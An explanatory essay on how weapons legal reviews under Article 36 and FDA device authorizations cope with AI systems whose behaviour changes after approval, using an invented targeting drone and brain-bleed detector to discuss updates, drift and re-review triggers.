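# Reviewing AI systems whose behavior changes after approval

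## What an approval covers and how AI behavior changes afterward

Many governments require a review of certain products, such as weapons and medical devices, before anyone may use or sell them. Military lawyers assess whether armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully, and medical regulators assess whether a new device is safe and effective enough to sell. In both cases, the reviewers examine one version of the product under stated conditions, and soldiers, doctors and patients then rely on the finding for years.

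Such reliance is reasonable for an artillery shell, which behaves in its tenth year much as it did in its first. But a developer may retrain an artificial intelligence (AI) system a month after the review or connect it to a new sensor, and the system's behavior can shift even when nobody modifies it. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that a weapons review ordinarily happens at a defined point, on the assumption that its finding will hold while the weapon is in use. Yet suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service and keep modifying it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has faced the same difficulty and concedes in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that it did not design its traditional rules for AI that adapts.

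The conditions of use are the places, targets, patients, operators and limits for which an approval holds. The approved baseline is the version of the system, together with its conditions of use, that the last full review covered. A system can depart from this baseline if its software changes or if the same software runs somewhere the reviewer never considered.

### Weapons review under Article 36

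A weapons review is a state's assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty to carry one out comes mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether the use of that weapon, means or method would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that party. The article leaves the procedure to each state.

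The words "in some or all circumstances" matter a great deal for AI. Some weapons, such as poison, are always unlawful, but most are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore tells reviewers to judge a weapon's design together with how forces expect to use it. They need to consider only its "normal or expected use", since almost any weapon can be misused. They can also attach conditions to an approval, which then become part of the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The guide gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be hard to use lawfully against targets among civilians. Goussac and Liivoja think a sound review of military AI has to identify conditions like these, because the lawfulness of many such systems depends more on the circumstances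 of use than on their design.

Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, though both review weapons as a matter of national policy. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a duty to review also follows from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. If they are right, a state could not avoid reviewing an updated system by classing it as an old one, because Common Article 1 does not refer to "new" weapons and continues to apply once a weapon is in the field. No international body verifies these reviews, which are conducted by the same state that wants the weapon.

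### Marketing authorization for medical software

In the United States, the maker of medical software generally needs a marketing authorization from FDA, which is permission to sell a device for a stated use. FDA grants one by three routes. On the 510(k) route, the maker must demonstrate the device's "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a similar product already legally on the market. Under the test in FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two must have the same intended use. The new device must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA then "clears" the device, usually within 90 days. The De Novo route, described in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, is for novel devices of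 low or moderate risk that have no predicate. A device that succeeds there can become the predicate for later ones. Premarket approval, the most stringent route, is for the highest-risk class, which includes devices that sustain life. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls for enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

The great majority of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. In an older count of 692 devices, in Foley & Lardner's *Exploring Regulatory Hurdles*, 668 had come through 510(k) and 21 through De Novo. The total has since doubled to more than 1,400 by March 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, with a record 331 in 2025. So for most of these products, FDA has found that one version, for one stated use, is as safe and effective as an earlier product. That finding does not extend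 to every later version, but under any of the three routes FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and how the maker will test and release each one. The agency explains how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

### Two invented systems

Suppose a drone that recognizes armored vehicles in its camera image is approved only for daylight use in open desert. Its recognition software is a locked model, meaning that its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training that determine each output) stay fixed until someone deliberately releases a new version. The approval limits place and light because AI is often what Goussac and Liivoja call brittle, meaning that its performance may degrade when operating conditions differ from those in its training data. Trials in the desert at noon give a reviewer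 little idea of how often the drone would mistake a tractor for a personnel carrier in a village at dusk.

The second invented system is a program that reads computed tomography (CT) scans of the head and flags suspected bleeding in the brain. Its approval rests on a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of true cases. If 5% of scans show a bleed, 10,000 scans include 500 bleeds, of which the program flags 450 and misses 50. Each percentage point of sensitivity lost in an update adds five missed bleeds per 10,000 scans, far too few for a radiologist to notice in daily work. The 90% figure is realistic, as *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% across 12 studies of commercial products.

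A program's measured sensitivity depends on the mix of patients. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, which covers 2,153 emergency scans, one program detected 84% of bleeds overall. It detected 94.1% when doctors had ordered the scan for a suspected blocked vessel, but 80.6% when they had ordered it for a suspected bleed. A hospital could therefore shift the program's measured sensitivity by several percentage points by changing which patients it scans.

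### How behavior changes after approval

A released update is any new version that the developer sends out, such as one with corrected code, a different alarm threshold, or a new model. Retraining repeats the training, typically with newer data, and produces new parameters. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as the scans of a single hospital. Retrained and fine-tuned models usually reach users as released updates. In online learning, the model keeps learning while in use, so changes reach users without a separate release.

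Behavior can also change while the model's parameters stay the same. Someone may replace a component, such as the drone's camera, or give the system new instructions or tools, such as a reworded prompt or access to a database. Performance may also change because the inputs and surroundings change, which engineers call drift.

| Kind of change | Who or what causes it | Does it leave a record? | Could a reviewer know beforehand? |
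|---|---|---|---|
| Released update | The developer | Yes: a version number and release notes | Yes, if the developer gives notice |
| Retraining | The developer | Usually: the data, the settings, the old and new models | The plan, yes; the resulting behavior, only after tests |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or a customer with access to the model | Depends on who does it | Often not, if a customer does it |
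| Online learning | Data from daily use, under rules that the developer chose | Only if the system saves copies of its parameters | That it will happen, yes; what the model will learn, no |
| Replaced component | A supplier, a repair workshop, the user | Usually in maintenance or purchase files, which the AI's developer may never see | Only if the supplier or user gives notice |
| New instructions or tools | The developer, a customer, an operator | Only if someone logs them | Planned ones, yes; improvised ones, no |
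| Drift | Patients, weather, opponents, other equipment | No, unless someone measures performance | The risk, yes; its date and size, rarely |

Unannounced changes are the difficult cases. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists two such risks. The first is that a device may perform worse when a general-purpose model from an outside supplier changes inside it, even though the device's maker has altered nothing. The second is that someone may modify the model without version control, so a reviewer cannot establish which version was running when an error occurred.

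Online learning poses a different problem, because even a complete record of a model's changes may not reveal its errors. IMDRF warns of feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose the CT program learned from radiologists' final reports. If radiologists looked less carefully at scans the program had not flagged, they would report some scans with bleeds as normal, and the program would learn to miss more bleeds of the same kind. A log of every parameter would record each change to the program but would not show that those reports were wrong.

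New equipment counts as a replaced component if it is part of the approved system and as drift if it is not. The drone's camera is part of the drone, so a new camera is a replaced component. A hospital's CT scanner is not part of the bleed software, so a new scanner changes only the software's inputs, though the effect may be just as large. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine and found that its performance differed considerably between them. The sample included only 130 cancers, so the results for each kind of machine are rough. Such variety among machines is normal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found a range of image-processing versions and settings across 498 UK machines, and software versions that changed over time, but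 it did not measure the effect on AI.

Even a system that passes a large test before use may need adjustment once it is deployed. Google's mammography system had done well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, the inputs differed enough that its alarm threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Such drift is accidental in a hospital, but on a battlefield an opponent can cause it deliberately by repainting vehicles or parking decoys.

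A reviewer may also learn something new about a system that has not changed at all. That is a matter for monitoring in service.

### Why the number of changed parameters is a poor guide

Counting the parameters that differ between two versions is not a reliable way to decide which changes are small enough to approve without close examination. In a neural network, the usual kind of model for reading images, each layer multiplies and adds up signals from the layer before, so changing a parameter near the start can affect every later layer. Many other parameters carry signals that their neighbors duplicate, so changing them has little effect.

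Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, cut the accuracy of a standard image classifier by 99.8% by reversing the sign of two parameters. One or two reversals also ruined the performance of programs that locate objects in pictures, which is roughly the drone's task. They had searched for the most critical parameters, so these results show a worst case rather than the effect of an ordinary update. By contrast, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed up to 98% of the connections in small networks that read handwritten characters, retraining as they went, and lost very little accuracy. Performance collapsed abruptly when roughly 1% of the connections were left. Larger networks may have other limits, but the pattern is worrying for a reviewer because a long run of harmless changes gave little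 warning of the harmful one.

In image classifiers, even the largest parameters are not reliably the most important ones. Chen (2026) found, in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, that the top 10% of units by weight overlapped by at most about 25% with the units that mattered most to accuracy. Removing that top 10% did permanent damage, but nearly all of the damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

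How much a small update changes a model's behavior also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers to raise the score of a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked examples instead, the score reached only 83%. Fixed matrices spread those numbers across a great many of the model's weights, so a developer could truthfully report either 13 trained parameters or a vast number of altered ones.

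The share of a model's parameters that must be fine-tuned to change its behavior also depends on what the model already tends to do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), one language model was already prone to expressing distress, and fine-tuning 5% of its trainable parameters was enough to make it do so about as much as full fine-tuning did. Teaching it an unrelated habit, such as answering English questions in Greek, took at least 25%.

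A reviewer learns far more by running both versions on the same cases. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compares two prototypes of a real brain-bleed detector on 996 scans, of which 103 showed a bleed. The earlier prototype found 80 of the bleeds and raised 22 false alarms. The later one found 91 and raised 44, or two more false alarms for each extra bleed found. Whether that is a good trade depends on the conditions of use. About 10% of those scans showed a bleed. At the invented program's rate of 5%, if both prototypes kept their error rates, 1,000 scans would yield about five more detected bleeds and 23 more false alarms, or more than four false alarms for each extra bleed.

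## How states carry out the first legal review of a weapon

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but states that review weapons mostly follow four steps, according to *A Functional Approach* (Copeland, 2024). Copeland was then a colonel in charge of operational and international law for the Australian Defence Force. Reviewers first decide whether the item needs a review. They then check it against the rules on specific weapons, then against the general rules that cover every weapon, and finally apply their government's own policy.

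### The traditional steps

Whether an item needs a review depends on how a state defines a weapon. Australia's 2005 definition, which the ICRC's guide quotes, includes targeting devices. A US working group proposed a narrower definition, limited to components that directly injure people or damage property. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists sights, laser designators, data links and software that processes target data among the items that need review. When British lawyers conclude that an item, such as a new tactical radio, needs no review, they record a "non-review" and still consider whether the item affects any equipment that does need one.

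Reviewers then look for a treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts this particular kind of weapon. Such rules cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people permanently, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments invisible to X-rays. Allies can reach different answers because they have joined different treaties, which is one reason Britain reviews equipment that another state has already approved. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. According to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), states were due to discuss the basis for a possible agreement in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Britain and Norway also take account of rules they expect in the near future, so their reviewers would have to consider those talks.

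If no specific rule settles the matter, the general prohibitions apply. One protects combatants from superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. To apply it, reviewers weigh the weapon's military purpose against medical evidence, such as the size of the wounds, the likely death rate and whether a field hospital could treat the injured. Another prohibits indiscriminate weapons, those that forces cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. Reviewers must also consider widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

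The ICRC would add a check against "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", both from the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, disagrees because he thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. The difference matters little for an artillery shell, but on the ICRC's view a reviewer might reject an autonomous weapon because no human decides whom it kills, even if it never hit the wrong person.

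National policy comes last, and Buchan does not count it as part of what Article 36 requires. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish the United States' legal review, which lawyers carry out, from a separate review in which senior officials decide whether an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon meets Defense Department policy. Both reviews use test and evaluation, the technical trials that establish what the weapon can do. Goussac and Liivoja think a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override any advice in favor of the weapon, but officials can still reject a weapon on other grounds if its expected use is found lawful.

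### Does decision-support software need a review?

Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support software, for example, sorts intelligence and suggests targets, and people decide whether to attack them. Buchan, drawing on press reports, describes two such systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. Analysts check the suggestions, and officers choose the targets.

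Article 36 also covers means of warfare. Buchan adopts a common definition of these as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He includes both systems because they help officers find people and buildings to attack, but excludes software that maps terrain or navigates. A state that defines the duty more narrowly could conclude that such systems need no review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program that ranks suspects might escape review there unless it formed an integral part of a weapon, whereas the British list would require a review.

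Goussac and Liivoja warn that an overly legalistic approach to these categories makes reviews less useful. They would look at what the software does and whether international law regulates that function. Their test seems better for software that changes. Terrain-mapping software affects offensive capability if planners use it to choose firing positions. One update could turn a mapping program into one that suggests targets. If the program never had a first review, a later reviewer would have no approved baseline to compare the update with.

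### What the traditional review leaves to the commander

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, but they have usually not applied the law on targeting. That law has three main rules. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to reduce that harm.

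Whether an attack complies with these rules depends on the facts at the time. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because she hears rustling. She has probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. But if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from those woods, the same shots are probably lawful. Lawyers could not have determined this beforehand by examining her rifle. The US government accordingly describes two stages of legal review, in which lawyers assess a new weapon once and then assess each operation that uses it. Its statement appears in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated research center.

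This division of labor assumes that a person makes the targeting decision. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision, and nobody can give the software legal advice before an attack. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland therefore concludes that the traditional review is not enough to determine whether such weapons are lawful.

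That may overstate the gap. In 2006 the ICRC was already advising reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism, and to consider the targeting rules as far as the weapon's expected use and foreseeable effects allowed. Buchan thinks this procedure is flexible enough to deal with AI. He imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. But Buchan's reviewer already has test results for different speeds, terrain and weather, which someone following the traditional steps would have to think to request.

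### The functional review

Copeland proposes making that analysis a separate step, the functional review. Australia put it into Part III of its revised guide to weapons reviews in 2024. The review concentrates on the software and on the functions that targeting law regulates. It can come before the traditional steps for a new weapon and after them for an existing weapon that gains AI.

Reviewers begin by listing the rules that govern each function and the standard of compliance the function must meet. They establish where and how forces intend to use the system, and they obtain its technical and performance data. The functions are then tested in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. After analyzing the legal risk in each setting, reviewers decide how much human control the system needs and confirm who is responsible for what. They also note any problems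 with reliability, predictability or explainability that add to the legal risk. States need not invent every scenario themselves, because the UN Institute for Disarmament Research launched a compendium of scenarios on autonomous weapons in July 2026. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) introduces the compendium.

The standard of compliance is likely to cause the most trouble. The targeting rules do not set a permissible error rate for a machine, so each state has to choose a figure and defend it.

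Copeland also spreads the review over the weapon's life. In the informative stage, lawyers explain the state's legal obligations to the people designing the system. The determinative stage includes the traditional steps and ends with a finding on whether forces may use the system. In the governance stage, officials monitor whether the system remains lawful in service. Buchan objects to continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change.

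States have strong reasons to start reviewing a weapon early. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), reviews typically come late in acquisition, when there is little chance to alter the design. Wood and Hamilton point out that a defect discovered so late forces costly rework of every version built on it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, which could consult them as they wished. Britain has gone some way toward earlier review. Its lawyers review a weapon when the defense ministry commits funds to developing a capability, again when it commits to buying particular equipment, and again when that equipment enters service, and they stay in contact with the procurement team in between.

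It is still unclear how well the functional review works in practice. Copeland announced in March 2024 that Australia would try it out over the next 12 to 24 months, a period that ended by March 2026. Australia does not appear to have published any results.

### Who conducts reviews, and how many states do

Some states give the review to a committee and others to one official. When the ICRC compiled its guide, six states had made their procedures available. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, though in Belgium and Norway the committee advised the head of defense. Australia and the United States relied on a senior lawyer who consulted experts. A committee makes it harder to leave out a relevant field of expertise. Sweden's, for example, included weapons researchers, medical staff and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry.

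In Britain, lawyers from the navy, army and air force review weapons at a defense ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command. One lawyer follows the weapon through development and drafts the review. The procurement team then checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer also signs the review. The technical check is especially valuable for AI. Buchan warns that a system's compliance "may be more luck than judgement" if it has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians but no one can explain why.

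Few states are known to conduct legal reviews of weapons. The usual estimate, fewer than 20, comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, so on that estimate roughly nine in ten have no known practice of reviewing weapons. The true number could be higher, since many states keep their reviews secret. Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews.

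Australia has tried to draw out more information through a series of expert meetings. Before the first, in Sydney in March 2023, researchers went through a decade of states' written submissions to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Sanders and Cavdarski, 2024) reports that positions on legal reviews had barely developed over that decade. The meeting produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, and participants said that deciding which modifications call for another review was an open problem. Experts from eight states attended the second meeting, in April 2024. Its report (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) describes legal review as "far from universal."

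At the third meeting, held in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025, government experts spent the first day presenting how their countries review weapons, particularly autonomous and AI-enabled ones. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarizes the presentations. These exchanges are voluntary and concern procedure. Findings on particular weapons are often classified, and even the UN group's draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, encourages states to share practices only within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Outsiders can therefore learn how some states say they review weapons, but can seldom check the quality of a given review.

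### The drone's review, step by step

The invented drone carries a small anti-tank warhead. It searches an area for armored vehicles and can attack on its own or wait for an operator to confirm the target. The figures below are also invented.

The drone is plainly a weapon, and its recognition software is an integral part of it, so it needs a review under any of the definitions above. No treaty the reviewing state has joined prohibits the drone. The warhead causes the same injuries as the anti-tank missiles already in service, so it raises no new issue of unnecessary suffering. It is harder to determine whether the drone is indiscriminate, because forces can aim it at military targets only as well as its software recognizes them.

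The functional review takes up that problem. Recognizing a vehicle engages the rule of distinction, but recognition alone cannot satisfy it, since the law also protects armored ambulances and crews who are surrendering. Proportionality depends on who is near the vehicle, which the software does not assess. Precautions require some means of calling off the attack. The state decides that the software may mistake at most 1% of civilian vehicles for armored ones. (How many tests would prove this is a separate matter.)

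| Trial | Civilian vehicles shown | Mistaken for armored vehicles | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert, daylight | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Open desert, dusk | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Village, daylight | 300 | 24 | 8% |

Only the daylight desert trial meets the standard. In that trial the drone mistook 0.5% of civilian vehicles for armored ones and recognized 90% of armored vehicles. But if it patrols an area with 200 civilian vehicles and 10 armored ones, it will on average pick out nine armored vehicles and one civilian vehicle, so one in ten of its targets will be civilian. At the village error rate, it would on average pick out 16 civilian vehicles, more than all the armored vehicles present. The reviewers conclude that the drone must not attack on its own, even in the desert.

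They could reject it for use at dusk and leave the matter there. They could also specify corrective actions that would let it pass a later review, an option that *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes, such as training the software on more images taken in low light. For daylight, their written finding follows the Australian formula that Buchan quotes, under which a weapon's use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations":

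- Forces use the drone only against armored vehicles, in open desert, in daylight and clear weather.
- An operator confirms each target on a live image, after checking for medical markings, signs of surrender and civilians nearby. The automatic attack mode stays off.
- The drone breaks off its attack if it loses contact with the operator.
- Commanders do not send it where they expect more than 20 civilian vehicles for each armored one.

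### What the file has to record

British lawyers list the trials and documents they relied on in the footnotes to their advice, so a later reader can trace each conclusion to its evidence. The ICRC's list of technical data includes failure rates but not training data, which a reviewer of AI also needs. The drone's file might look like this:

| Entry | What the drone's file contains | What a later reviewer can do with it |
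|---|---|---|
| Version | Release number, a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, camera type | Confirm that the drone in the field is the one that passed |
| Training data | Sources and dates of the images, terrain, light, number of each type of vehicle | See what retraining added or removed |
| Test results | Every test image, with the software's output for each | Run a new version on the same images |
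| Environment | Terrain, light, weather and altitude in each trial | Tell whether a proposed use falls outside the tested conditions |
| Assumptions | At most 20 civilian vehicles per armored one; operators can identify vehicles on the live image; opponents do not disguise vehicles | Notice when events have undermined the finding, even if the software is the same |
| Legal basis | Treaties in force for the state, the 1% standard and the reasons for it | Reconsider the finding if the law or the standard changes |

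Much of this material belongs to the manufacturer. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can keep companies from sharing it with states. The ICRC advises states to obtain all relevant data before buying a weapon, not to rely on the seller's opinion that it is lawful, and to give reviewers the power to order tests. If the software will change, the purchase contract should require the manufacturer to provide the same data for every later version, since the state will have less bargaining power once it depends on the drone.

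The individual test results matter more than the averages. A new version of the drone's software might also mistake 5 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles for armored ones, and a reviewer who had only the old figure of 0.5% would see no change. A reviewer who had the old result for each image might find that the earlier version misidentified five tractors and the new one misidentified five ambulances.

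## Deciding when a changed weapon needs another legal review

A reviewer with the old result for every test image can work out what an update did to the drone, but only if someone decides the update needs review. Article 36 requires a review of any "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but its drafters didn't define "new". Changing a rifle's sling obviously doesn't make it a new weapon, while giving a remotely piloted drone the ability to pick its own targets obviously does. Most updates to military AI fall between these cases, and the rule a state uses to sort them is its re-review trigger. States and scholars favor different triggers, which give different results even for quite ordinary updates.

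### Rival definitions of a new weapon

Buchan collects several of the definitions, including the one in the ICRC's 2006 guide. The guide counts an existing weapon as new if someone has modified it "in a way that alters its function". It also counts any weapon that has passed a legal review but is "subsequently modified", however small the change. A software update that made the drone worse at telling tractors from personnel carriers would not alter its function, so only the second criterion would cover it. That criterion would also cover an update that only corrected a spelling mistake on the operator's screen.

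Britain sends a weapon back to its reviewers after "any change" in its use or capability. This low threshold covers changes in how forces use a weapon, even if the weapon itself is unchanged. The extra work is manageable if lawyers can deal with trivial changes quickly. British lawyers already record a "non-review" for equipment that doesn't need a review, and they could do the same for a change as minor as correcting a spelling mistake.

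Buchan would require a new review for fewer changes. He considers an existing weapon new only after a material change, which reviewers must judge case by case. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if developers modify it to pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks. An AI-enabled drone does not need one if developers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. These cases are easy to judge because the first change adds an offensive function and the second doesn't affect the software's decisions. Retraining can change those decisions without adding an offensive function, and the "material change" standard gives reviewers little guidance on whether that requires a new review.

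The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the most specific trigger. A modified version of an autonomous weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures expected from an opponent "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the modified version falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. A program manager can therefore compare the update with the old approval feature by feature. Countermeasures belong on the list because a new kind of decoy can make good software unreliable. But the rule applies to "modified versions" of a weapon, and it is unclear whether an unmodified drone counts as one when forces send it somewhere new.

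### Three separate checks in the United States

Directive 3000.09 governs the senior policy review. Legal review and technical testing have their own triggers, so an update can require one of the three checks without requiring the others.

*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough for the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, explains the legal requirements. Defense Department policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under the Army's own regulation, if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again.

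Autonomous weapons go through senior review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. It needs approval again before forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. A substantially different version goes through both reviews. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), though a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

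Testing has the lowest threshold, because the Department of Defense requires the armed services to test any change made to a weapon after its first operational trials. They must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. The Congressional Research Service interprets the requirement to include changes that result from machine learning. But testers check whether a weapon still works as intended, and a weapon that does can still be unlawful to use in a village.

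Whether a weapon needs senior approval can depend entirely on the procedure for using it. The US company Anduril makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive indicated that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so forces reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If a commander dropped that step, the weapon would become autonomous with no change to its code. Similarly, the invented drone's reviewers left its automatic attack mode installed and told operators to keep it off. A review trigger limited to new software releases would not cover an order to turn that mode on.

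### Should review be continuous?

Most of these triggers assume a distinct change that someone can examine. Australia goes further, and its lifecycle review continues while a weapon is in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this, because only a material change makes a weapon new. Goussac and Liivoja instead call Common Article 1 "a more natural foundation" for reviewing systems whose functioning or effects may change after forces field them.

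The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan on this point. The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, not its use in the field. Writing an update is a kind of development and installing it is a kind of adoption, so the article can cover an updated weapon if the update makes the weapon new. But it does not require Australia to review a drone whose software is unchanged but whose error rate has risen because the opponent repainted its trucks, though Australia may have good reasons to do so anyway.

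The article's wording supports some of the other triggers better than others. A weapon with an altered function is new in the ordinary sense of the word, but a modification alone does not make a weapon new, so the second half of the ICRC's definition is hard to derive from the article. Britain's reference to a change in use has some support, because the article also covers new methods of warfare. But Buchan takes a method to be a general way of using a weapon, not soldiers' battlefield tactics. On that view, attacking with a swarm of drones for the first time would need a review as a new method, but moving one drone from sand to snow would not.

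The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so the American list does not have to fit Article 36, but its references to environments and targets fit the article's phrase "in some or all circumstances" well. The drone's reviewers examined its use in the desert and never considered snow. One could argue that a state planning to use the drone in snow has not finished its first review, whether or not the drone is new.

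Buchan thinks a state must review a weapon again when its obligations under international law change. That is sensible, but the word "new" cannot explain this duty, because the weapon itself has not changed. Common Article 1 does not depend on that word, so it could explain the duty, at least for changes in the law of war.

Goussac and Liivoja treat Common Article 1 as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. A state that fields military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken such a step.

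Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before forces field a new weapon, but he argues that this duty differs from the one in Article 36. Article 36 applies earlier, from the first study of a weapon, and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Common Article 1 concerns only the law of war. A more practical drawback is that reasonable diligence sets no timetable. It is a good reason not to ignore a weapon's updates, but it doesn't help a state choose which of 40 updates deserves a week of a lawyer's time.

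In practice, the dispute is mainly about changes that arrive without a release. Applying Buchan's test case by case requires someone with legal and technical knowledge to look at every update, if only for ten minutes, and for released updates that already goes some way toward lifecycle review. In online learning, there is no obvious moment to consider whether a change was material. Yet Buchan warns that a system that learns in use may develop unlawful behavior even after comprehensive testing. A state could try to approve learned behavior in advance or detect it through monitoring, but the material-change test alone requires neither.

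### Lessons from cyber weapons

Military lawyers have already faced this problem with cyber weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano write that developers generally design a cyber tool for one operation or target and may have to modify it frequently, so it may need repeated reviews, even during hostilities. For AI, they propose borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that standard, "significant changes" call for a new review, but "minor changes" that do not affect a tool's operational effects do not.

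Vestner and Borgesano concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. Still, the reference to effects is useful for AI because it determines when testing should happen. Only tests of the retrained version can show whether the weapon's effects have changed, so they have to come before lawyers decide whether the change is minor.

Cyber practice is also less formal about who conducts the review. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and combines the review with the duty to take precautions in attack. Vestner and Borgesano think this could be a useful model for AI. Buchan notes that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can replace a formal review.

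This arrangement is fast, but it suits cyber tools better than the drone's software. A lawyer who helps plan a cyber operation usually knows which network the tool will attack. A drone update may run on hundreds of drones for months, in places the lawyer who cleared it never considered. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field have the technical knowledge to review AI, or can reach experts who have it.

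Vestner and Borgesano note that a state acquiring software must review it even if the state offering it has already done so. By the same logic, allies that fly the same model of drone and share an update would each have to decide whether the update needed a review.

### Three updates to the drone

Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical drone offers three updates. The first is a battery patch that improves power management and extends the drone's flight time from 40 minutes to 44. The second retrains the recognition software on pictures of vehicles in snow so that forces can use the drone in a northern winter. The third lowers the confidence threshold for engagement from 0.9 to 0.7. The software scores each vehicle from 0 to 1 for how strongly it resembles an armored vehicle, and proposes it as a target if the score is at or above the threshold.

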